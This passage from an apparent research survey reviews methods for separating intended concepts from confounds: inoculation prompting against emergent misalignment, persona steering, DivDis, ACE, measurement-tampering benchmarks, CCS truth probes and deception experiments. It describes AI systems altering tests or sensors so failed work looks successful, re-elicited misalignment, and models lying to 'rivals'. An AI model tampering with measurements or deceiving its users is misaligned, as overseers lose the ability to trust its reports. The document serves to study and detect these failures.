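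Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To test this, they first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then prevented the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing it from learning to write in capitals. If this explanation is right, inoculation shrinks the quantity that GRASP uses to find the confound. Using both methods together could backfire, because the strongest remaining part would more likely be the target.

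Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning on insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the model still learned to write insecure code. The method requires no access to the model's internals, but the developer has to know which unwanted trait to ask for.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, show how much it matters to know what the confound is. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a lower one. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. Instructions that named another concept, such as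 food, worked much worse. Small differences in wording can matter too. In a task where the confound was agreeing with the user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

The confound can also remain in the model and reappear under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly, with an instruction to do so. When given this instruction again after training, the model gave misaligned answers to the general questions about 22% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% of the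 time if GPT-4.1 had written them.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly bring the behaviour back produce activations close to those of the original instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than the similarity of the texts did. A prompt's meaning seems to matter less than one would hope. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that marks unsafe training text with an invented word, and even prompts that negated the instruction often brought the behaviour back.

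The educational version of the insecure code data has the same problem. GPT-4.1 trained on it looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite this data as evidence that an unsurprising persona does not spread to other subjects, but at least in GPT-4.1, some misalignment was present and needed a cue to appear.

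### Supplying the confound as a vector

The persona vector method uses both a named confound and access to the model's internals. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure starts from a description of a trait and computes a vector by subtracting the mean activation without the trait from the mean activation with it. In preventative steering, the developer adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. Like GRASP, preventative steering aims to prevent a new habit without deleting the concept, but someone has to describe the trait first.

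In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three open models, using training data that taught either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making things up). Fine-tuning without steering raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. The strongest steering they tried reduced sycophancy to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, but left hallucination at 70% or more. Scores on the MMLU exam barely changed.

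The hallucination vector reduced harmful answers much more than it reduced hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering restored many of them. That side effect was beneficial, but in Llama-3.1-8B the sycophancy vector raised the success rate of the same attempts from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small increase could be noise.

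Persona vectors do better against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that persona vectors and a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs each reduced it by about 95%. But the penalty also prevented the model from learning harmless tasks that required behaviour very different from the original model's. The paper recommends mixing carefully selected examples of safe behaviour into the training data, which requires someone to supply examples without the confound.

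## How much do unlabelled examples help?

In the relaxed version of the problem, a developer can collect biographies of male nurses and female professors but doesn't know which of these people are nurses. Several methods use these unlabelled biographies to train a profession classifier and a gender classifier at the same time.

### Two heads for the same labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, a network with several output layers, or heads, on top of shared inner layers. Every head learns to fit the labels of the ambiguous set. A penalty also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled examples. The full loss is

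L = Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ R(fᵢ)

Here L_fit is the ordinary classification loss of head fᵢ on the labelled examples, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the other two terms. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples:

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of answers a and b, and p(a, b) is how often the heads give that pair. I is zero if one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The last term, R, penalises a head if its answers are distributed very differently from the labels, which prevents it from classifying every unlabelled person as a nurse.

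Suppose the unlabelled biographies come equally from all four combinations of gender and profession. The labels fix the answers for female nurses (1) and male professors (0), which leaves four rules that fit them perfectly:

| Rule | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female professor | Male professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse or woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
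| Nurse and woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two heads that follow the same balanced rule, such as "woman", share one bit of information, the maximum. "Nurse" and "woman" share none, so DivDis favours that pair. The two mixed rules also disagree on exactly the male nurses and female professors, but they share 0.12 bits. R also penalises them, because one gives "yes" for 75% of people and the other for 25%, instead of half.

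To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled examples by how strongly the heads disagree, obtain labels for the first few and keep the head that gets the most right. In the biographies, one correct label for a male nurse would be enough.

The tests of DivDis used datasets stripped of every labelled example that broke the correlation. The unlabelled examples still included every combination of the correlated concepts. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with 16 labels used to choose between two heads.

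| Dataset | Target | Confound | Standard training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Words such as "never" | 22.8 | 71.5 |

The 16 labels alone don't explain the improvement. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on Waterbirds and used labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned the background. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that trained directly on 128 labelled examples from the test distribution.

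### How often the concepts have to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains its models one after the other. The first learns normally and usually picks up the easier concept. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples. Its extra loss on each of these is

−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0))

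where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for each answer. If both models are 90% sure that someone is a nurse, the loss is 1.71. If the second is 90% sure of the opposite, it falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT works in a simple case where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data cover the combinations missing from training, the second will use only shape. On coloured digits, they raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% with D-BAT. They kept whichever of the two models had the higher validation accuracy, which can identify the shape model only if the validation set includes labels for digits whose colour and shape point to different answers.

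DivDis and D-BAT make different assumptions about the unlabelled data. The table shows the quantity each method minimises, for a pair of heads where one has correctly learned profession and the other gender. The calculation assumes equal numbers of men and women, and of nurses and professors.

| People for whom the concepts disagree | Shared information, in bits (DivDis) | Agreement between heads (D-BAT) |
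|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.19 | 25% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

DivDis suits unlabelled data in which the concepts are unrelated. If the concepts give opposite answers for every person, DivDis scores the correct pair of heads as badly as two identical heads, because each head's answer can still be predicted from the other's. D-BAT suits data in which the concepts always disagree. If they sometimes agree, D-BAT still pushes the second model to contradict the first, even on female nurses, for whom both should predict "nurse".

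*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern on pictures that combined a digit with a vehicle. Each method had its own best rate of disagreement, and accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Adjusting the penalty's strength or adding heads did not make up for the loss.

A developer can't easily check the rate, because that would require knowing both concepts for each person. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) needs only a lower bound on it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general context. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a classification problem with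 labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another.

ACE trains its heads to disagree only where they already disagree most. With two heads, its loss on the unlabelled examples is

(1/k) · Σ [ℓ(0, f₁) + ℓ(1, f₂)] over S₀₁ + (1/k) · Σ [ℓ(1, f₁) + ℓ(0, f₂)] over S₁₀

S₀₁ contains the k examples most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, S₁₀ contains the k examples most likely to get the reverse, and ℓ is the usual loss for the answer shown. With 1,000 unlabelled biographies and a lower bound of 10%, k would be 50. Training pushes the heads further toward opposite answers on these 100 biographies, and they can still agree on the other 900.

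Across six datasets with complete correlation, ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods when the concepts disagreed on 10% of the examples. With a bound of 50%, it beat them at disagreement rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. A developer therefore has to guess the disagreement rate to choose a bound, although Daniels and colleagues also describe a way to estimate it without labels. They used labelled test data to match heads to concepts, so these results measure how good the candidate heads are, not how well someone could choose between them.

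### Why disagreement does not settle the choice

Even with unlabelled biographies, DivDis trains the same two heads for a developer who wants to detect nurses and one who wants to detect women. Nothing in the data indicates which head each developer needs.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could sometimes choose the right head without any new labels. For pictures that combined a digit with a vehicle, they made heat maps of the regions that affected each head. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the vehicle was the target could choose the right head from the heat maps for a single training picture. SHIFT requires the same kind of judgement, but about many features instead of two heads. The judgement would be much harder if the heads differed in a way that no heat map could show, such as when one tracks whether a statement is true and the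 other whether it is widely believed.

An automatic rule for choosing between concepts has to favour one kind. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that an ACE agent learned to collect the coin in the game where ordinary agents learn to run to the right. The agent received no new reward information from the changed levels. Both objectives fit every reward it had received, so the preference for the coin must have come from an assumption in the method or from a person.

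Self-training, another automatic rule, has the classifier label the unlabelled examples and then train on those labels. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) shows that this can reduce reliance on a confound if the classifier is accurate enough initially. On one set of coloured digits, where initial accuracy was only 72%, self-training lowered it to 67%. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes a similar failure in classifiers that were meant to recognise gender but had learned hair colour. Their mistakes on blond men and dark-haired women became training labels, and training on them suppressed every feature other than hair colour. The original biographies classifier usually misclassified male nurses and female professors, so self-training would probably make its predictions follow gender even more closely.

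The unlabelled data must also contain exceptions to the correlation. When *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* removed all the blond men and non-blond women from the unlabelled pictures, self-training barely changed the accuracy of the standard classifiers. DivDis would have the same problem, because the predictions of a hair-colour head and a gender head would match on every picture.

Even with plenty of exceptions, the target may not be among the candidates. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of heads can disagree with each other on at least half of the examples while every head is no better than chance. The four rules in the earlier table give a small example. Suppose three heads have learned "woman", "nurse or woman" and "nurse and woman", and are tested on one male nurse and one female professor. Any two heads disagree about at least one of the two people, but none gets both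 professions right.

DivDis and D-BAT often find the target because the concepts that networks learn most readily tend to be the ones people care about. Their success depends heavily on the network. With the second-best of the pretrained networks that Benoit and colleagues tried, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4% on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, even when they always picked the better head. With five heads it reached 48.4%. In an experiment with D-BAT, they changed only the unlabelled images, and accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.4% for one type of network but rose from 56.7% to 77.0% for another.

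### When several sensors can be wrong together

In measurement tampering, an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. The target is whether the task succeeded, and the confound is whether every measurement indicates success.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this problem. Each has a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a wider untrusted set, in which some measurements are false. The trusted set is therefore an ambiguous set. The untrusted examples come with measurements but without the truth. This is more information than the relaxed problem provides, because the measurements amount to labels for the confound.

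| Dataset | What counts as success | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and text description of the vault's contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions |
| Stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 3,825 |
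| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three traces that should then appear in a rewritten version | 5,313 |
| Functions | A program does what its description asks | Results of test cases | 113,560 |

In one of the diamond programs, earlier lines change the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and describes a diamond. A robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, so this example is a fake positive. A real positive is an example where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

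The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves or had GPT-4 generate it, so no model learned to tamper. They scored each detector by its AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones. They used detectors trained on the true labels as a ceiling.

### Finding the falsified readings

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements, in the hope that a model would have to work out what had really happened to the diamond. They then tried several ways of turning these models into tampering detectors. The simple baselines were to train a model on the trusted set alone, or to use its confidence that all the measurements would be positive. The other methods were:

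- Probing for evidence of tampering. A probe learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. Contradictions suggest a failed attempt at tampering, and the hope is that successful attempts look similar inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing. A probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, because fake positives may look more unusual than real ones.
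- Probing after concept erasure (PACE). The researchers erase the direction that separates untrusted examples with all-positive measurements from the rest, then train a probe on the trusted set.
- Exclusion fine-tuning. They withhold part of the untrusted data when training the model's overall prediction, so that it has less reason to treat tampering as a route to a positive answer.

PACE shows why the untrusted measurements are so useful. Concept erasure fails on the ambiguous set because it removes the target along with the confound. In the untrusted diamond data, however, 40% of examples are real positives, 10% are fake positives and the rest have at least one negative measurement. Let T be +1 if the diamond is there and N be +1 if all the measurements are positive, and −1 otherwise. T and N then agree in about 90% of cases. In the earlier two-dimensional example, erasing the direction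 for N at this rate of agreement left a score proportional to 5T − 4N:

| Example | T | N | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fake positive | −1 | +1 | −9 |

The trusted set contains only real positives and negatives, but these are enough to show that higher scores mean success. Fake positives get the lowest scores, even though none are labelled. With fewer fake positives in the data, the scores of the trusted examples would move closer to zero, and noise could hide the difference between them. This fits the diamond experiments, where PACE outperformed the other methods only when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

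### How close the detectors came

The results varied a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | Better than the simple baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Four methods | Disputed within the paper |
| Stories | Evidence of tampering, dirtiness, PACE | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Mainly evidence of tampering and dirtiness | Well below |
| Functions | None clearly | Far below |

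Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently. They write in one place that no method comes close to the ceiling, but their summary table lists four that do. The accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, reports that no method comes close on the benchmark as a whole, and that probing for evidence of tampering works best on most of the datasets.

That method depends on failed tampering attempts leaving evidence. For example, hacking only one of two cameras produces contradictory footage. The text and function datasets contain no evidence this strong, and the researchers consider its absence unrealistic. A system that always tampered successfully would also leave no contradictions to learn from. The model also predicted the measurements less well in the function dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests compared with 0.97 for the diamond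 measurements.

Probes trained on the trusted set alone could do worse than chance. In the stories, their AUROC was well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

These results are from 2023, on models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The best later result appears to be from Daniels and colleagues, who report that in 2025 ACE was competitive with the earlier methods on the benchmark. ACE's task was harder because it had only the trusted labels and the unlabelled untrusted examples, without the untrusted measurements. But being competitive with the earlier methods still leaves the gap to the ceiling on most of the datasets.

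Tampering also gives developers a way to choose between two heads. Real success almost always produces positive measurements, but tampering can also produce them without success. If one head has learned to detect success and the other has learned to predict the measurements, the first should give fewer positive answers. A developer who has the untrusted measurements can check more directly which head predicts them, and keep the other. This check wouldn't reveal whether the remaining head had learned to detect success or some third concept.

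### A favourable test for interpretability

When Marks set out the general problem in 2024, he argued that measurement tampering should be an especially good case for interpretability. A classifier that predicts whether a diamond is safe by predicting what the cameras will show must represent the cameras and use that representation to produce its answer, while a classifier that tracks the diamond itself does not need to represent them. A person would therefore only have to find out whether the output depends on the cameras, which is more like spotting gender features in a profession classifier than telling "true" from "true according to smart humans".

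Marks therefore called for interpretability methods that beat all others on this benchmark, and worried that tools that couldn't would struggle elsewhere. Nobody appears to have met this challenge. ACE doesn't require anyone to understand the network's internals. Daniels and colleagues describe interpretability as still far from reliably predicting how networks behave on unfamiliar data. The 2023 probes use activations, but they came before the challenge, and no person interprets what they detect.

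This may reflect a lack of attempts more than repeated failure. One commenter on the benchmark's announcement was disappointed that the paper had only two citations at the time, and said they had found no other work on the forum that used the datasets.

The benchmark is also a less favourable test than the story about cameras. Its models have all learned to predict the measurements, so even a good detector will contain features for them, and only ablation could show whether it relies on those features. In the function dataset, the model's input includes the tests, which help specify what the program should do. A good classifier would have a legitimate reason to use them, so removing every feature related to tests might make it worse. The diamond dataset seems the best place to start, because the classifier does not need to know what the vault will report to tell whether a program moves or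 replaces the diamond.

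## Can a probe find what is true rather than what someone believes?

When a model answers questions instead of predicting sensor readings, the target is the true answer, and the usual confound is the answer that a user, a grader or a character in the text would give. The two agree on most questions that people can check. Researchers have still tried to find a direction for truth, either by using logic instead of labels or by training a probe on questions with known answers and hoping it transfers to other questions.

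### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x⁻ ("Are cats mammals? No"). CCS runs the language model on both texts and records the activations at the end of each.

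The most obvious difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

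The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to zero. Here is the loss of four possible probes on the question about cats:

| Probe | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
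| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An accurate CCS probe and its reverse have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. They also describe how conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone.

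In 2022, CCS, which is trained without labels, averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment that made the models choose the two answers equally often, and logistic regression trained with labels was 83.7% accurate.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, which weakens this evidence because the unusual prompt may have confused the model without making it imitate mistakes. The team did not test CCS on models that were lying.

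Another of their results suggested that logical consistency contributed little to the probe's accuracy. They subtracted the activation for x⁻ from the one for x⁺ and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This method was 70.1% accurate without using the consistency loss.

### Any yes-or-no property obeys the same logic

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. Now imagine a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

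[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words.

A second theorem covers less confident probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the two halves of a pair. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer, but the sum is still 0.1 away from one. The confidence loss also stays the same if it includes Farquhar and colleagues' correction, which treats probabilities near one like those near zero. Reversing the answers to any set of questions this way therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

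The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. A linear probe needs a feature in the activations that takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair. Whether the final answer matches the opinion of a character called Alice would qualify, if the network represents it, but whether the text has an even number of words probably wouldn't. The practical question is which of the suitable features CCS picks.

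Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, starting CCS from 50 random initialisations in each experiment:

- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Every unsupervised method then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and a clustering method mostly separated the two words instead, as did many of the CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy.
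- They added a sentence stating whether Alice thought the review was positive, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review.
- They asked for the topic of a text after a few worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted that she would be wrong about new companies too, while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly still gave the right topic.

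Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. The two-dimensional example shows why the unsupervised methods missed it. Suppose the difference between the halves of each pair is (1·T, 2·N) plus equal noise on both axes, where T depends on the review and N on Alice's unrelated opinion. The differences vary most along the second axis, so PCA returns only Alice's opinion. A probe trained on labels for T would ignore N, because the two concepts don't coincide here.

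The second experiment doesn't clearly separate truth from belief. Its prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and always copies, so a model that treated this description as true should predict that the next answer will match hers. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead have detected only whether the text used the same word, "positive" or "negative", both times. The experiment shows that CCS can miss the right answer, but it doesn't establish that CCS found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

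### Replies and later versions

Burns argued in 2022 that a model would probably contain only a few features that behave like truth, so one could list them and identify which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Additional logical constraints would exclude a feature that tracks an arbitrary word such as "Banana", but a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

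The same paper's results for T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, were more encouraging. One mention of Alice's opinion was not enough to pull the methods away from the right answer, so the team repeated it in several ways. Her hidden dislike of companies had no clear effect on accuracy. Further training can apparently make the right answer more prominent, but a developer can't rely on this without a way to check it.

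Later work has improved CCS without removing this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a version that groups the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, to weaken prominent features other than knowledge. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the search as an equation with an exact solution. Their version performs about as well as CCS and does not depend on the random starting point. That would remove the disagreement between runs, but the method can still find a feature other than knowledge.

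Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated this kind of test on newer models and more methods. One method was an easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to harder questions. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems and added a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense reduced it by less than 2, presumably because the model represents these features less prominently.

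Farquhar and colleagues also used comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, which have separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was factually correct, the answers of every method except one that combined many PCA directions matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Nobody had inserted a distracting word or character here, so this is probably the most realistic version of their result.

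Their other experiments exposed two further problems. CCS relies on a mixture of true and false statements, but a developer looking for malicious code would have mostly harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used these examples, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. The methods' predictions were also about as confident for political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as for maths. Adding the easy labels to CCS, or combining many probes, helped in only some of the tests.

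### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong

Labels for easy questions are a natural addition because people can usually answer some questions with confidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained on such questions still identifies the correct answers when the model gives wrong ones. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob".

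They did this for twelve datasets and eight models, with a separate fine-tuning for each combination. Bob's errors followed a rule:

| Dataset | Alice accepts | Bob accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The correct sum | The correct sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Cities north of the equator | Cities with a longitude above zero |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs whose first sentence implies the second | Decides by negation words such as "not" |

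For 45 + 38, for example, Alice accepts 83, Bob accepts 93, and both reject 84. In four of the datasets, the prompt asked what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. A model that gave Bob's opinion was therefore answering correctly, and the probe had to recover the truth from that same model.

The prompts with Alice's name are ambiguous because every label fits both "the correct answer" and "the answer the model is about to give". A probe that learned the second would reproduce Bob's errors on prompts with his name. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

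They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, both at the final layer. In the hardest test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between them.

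| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Difference of means with correction | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

CCS and PCA recovered less, but they rarely switched to predicting the model's output, and their accuracy on Alice's questions was a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's. CCS and PCA need no labels, so Mallen and colleagues could also train them on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This did not help, as CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%.

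The layer mattered a lot. Early layers contained little information about the answer, probes on middle layers transferred best, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without using Bob's prompts. They measured each probe's AUROC on data like its training data, then took the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reached 0.90, for instance, they would take the first to reach 0.88.

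They also tried to detect untruthful answers without predicting the correct ones. They recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. The best detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

### How much the fine-tuning helped

Most of these numbers are for models that had just learned to compute the truth about one narrow task. Every fine-tuned model was trained to give both Alice's correct answers and Bob's wrong ones, with little other knowledge competing for the model's capacity. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that an ordinary model represents what every person knows in every context. A name in the prompt also indicated which rule to apply.

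For the arithmetic datasets, there is a further reason to expect the network to represent the truth. The simplest way to find Bob's answer is to compute the correct one and change its first digit, so the network needs the correct answer even when it is about to give a wrong one. This can't explain the results on every dataset, because Bob judges sentence pairs by negation words and hemispheres by longitude, and neither method requires the correct answer. The best probe still recovered 86% and 92% of the gap on these two datasets in the hardest test, compared with 81% for addition.

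Mallen and colleagues tested other ways the experiment might have been too easy. They had mostly used LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. With full fine-tuning, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. Prompt wording made more difference. When they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on questions written in many styles instead of one, average recovery across all methods fell from 63% to 41%, and CCS fell from 67% to slightly below zero. Ending each varied prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought the average back to 61%.

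More fundamentally, the design cannot separate truth from Alice's beliefs, because Alice is always right and a probe for "what Alice would answer" would score exactly as well as a probe for truth. Such a probe is plausible. Probes trained on Bob's answers in his prompts also tended to keep predicting his answers in Alice's prompts, so the networks apparently represented both characters' answers whichever name appeared. The experiment shows that a probe can separate a correct answer from the model's output, but a test of truth against belief would need questions that Alice gets wrong.

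### When a truth probe turns upside down

A simpler experiment shows what can go wrong when every training label fits both the truth and the model's answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter always stands for the same bit.

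For allies, the answer the game requires is the secret bit itself, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. For rivals, the required answer is the opposite bit, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.8 for the required answer. Jayabahu trained some probes on allies only and others on both kinds of trial, then tested all of them on new trials with rivals. The table shows their AUROC for the truth at the final layer.

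| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

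The last column shows that a linear probe could still read the truth, so the AUROC of 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide it. But the probes trained on both kinds of trial had an important advantage, because they used disambiguating labels (the truth about trials with rivals) and about twice as many examples in total.

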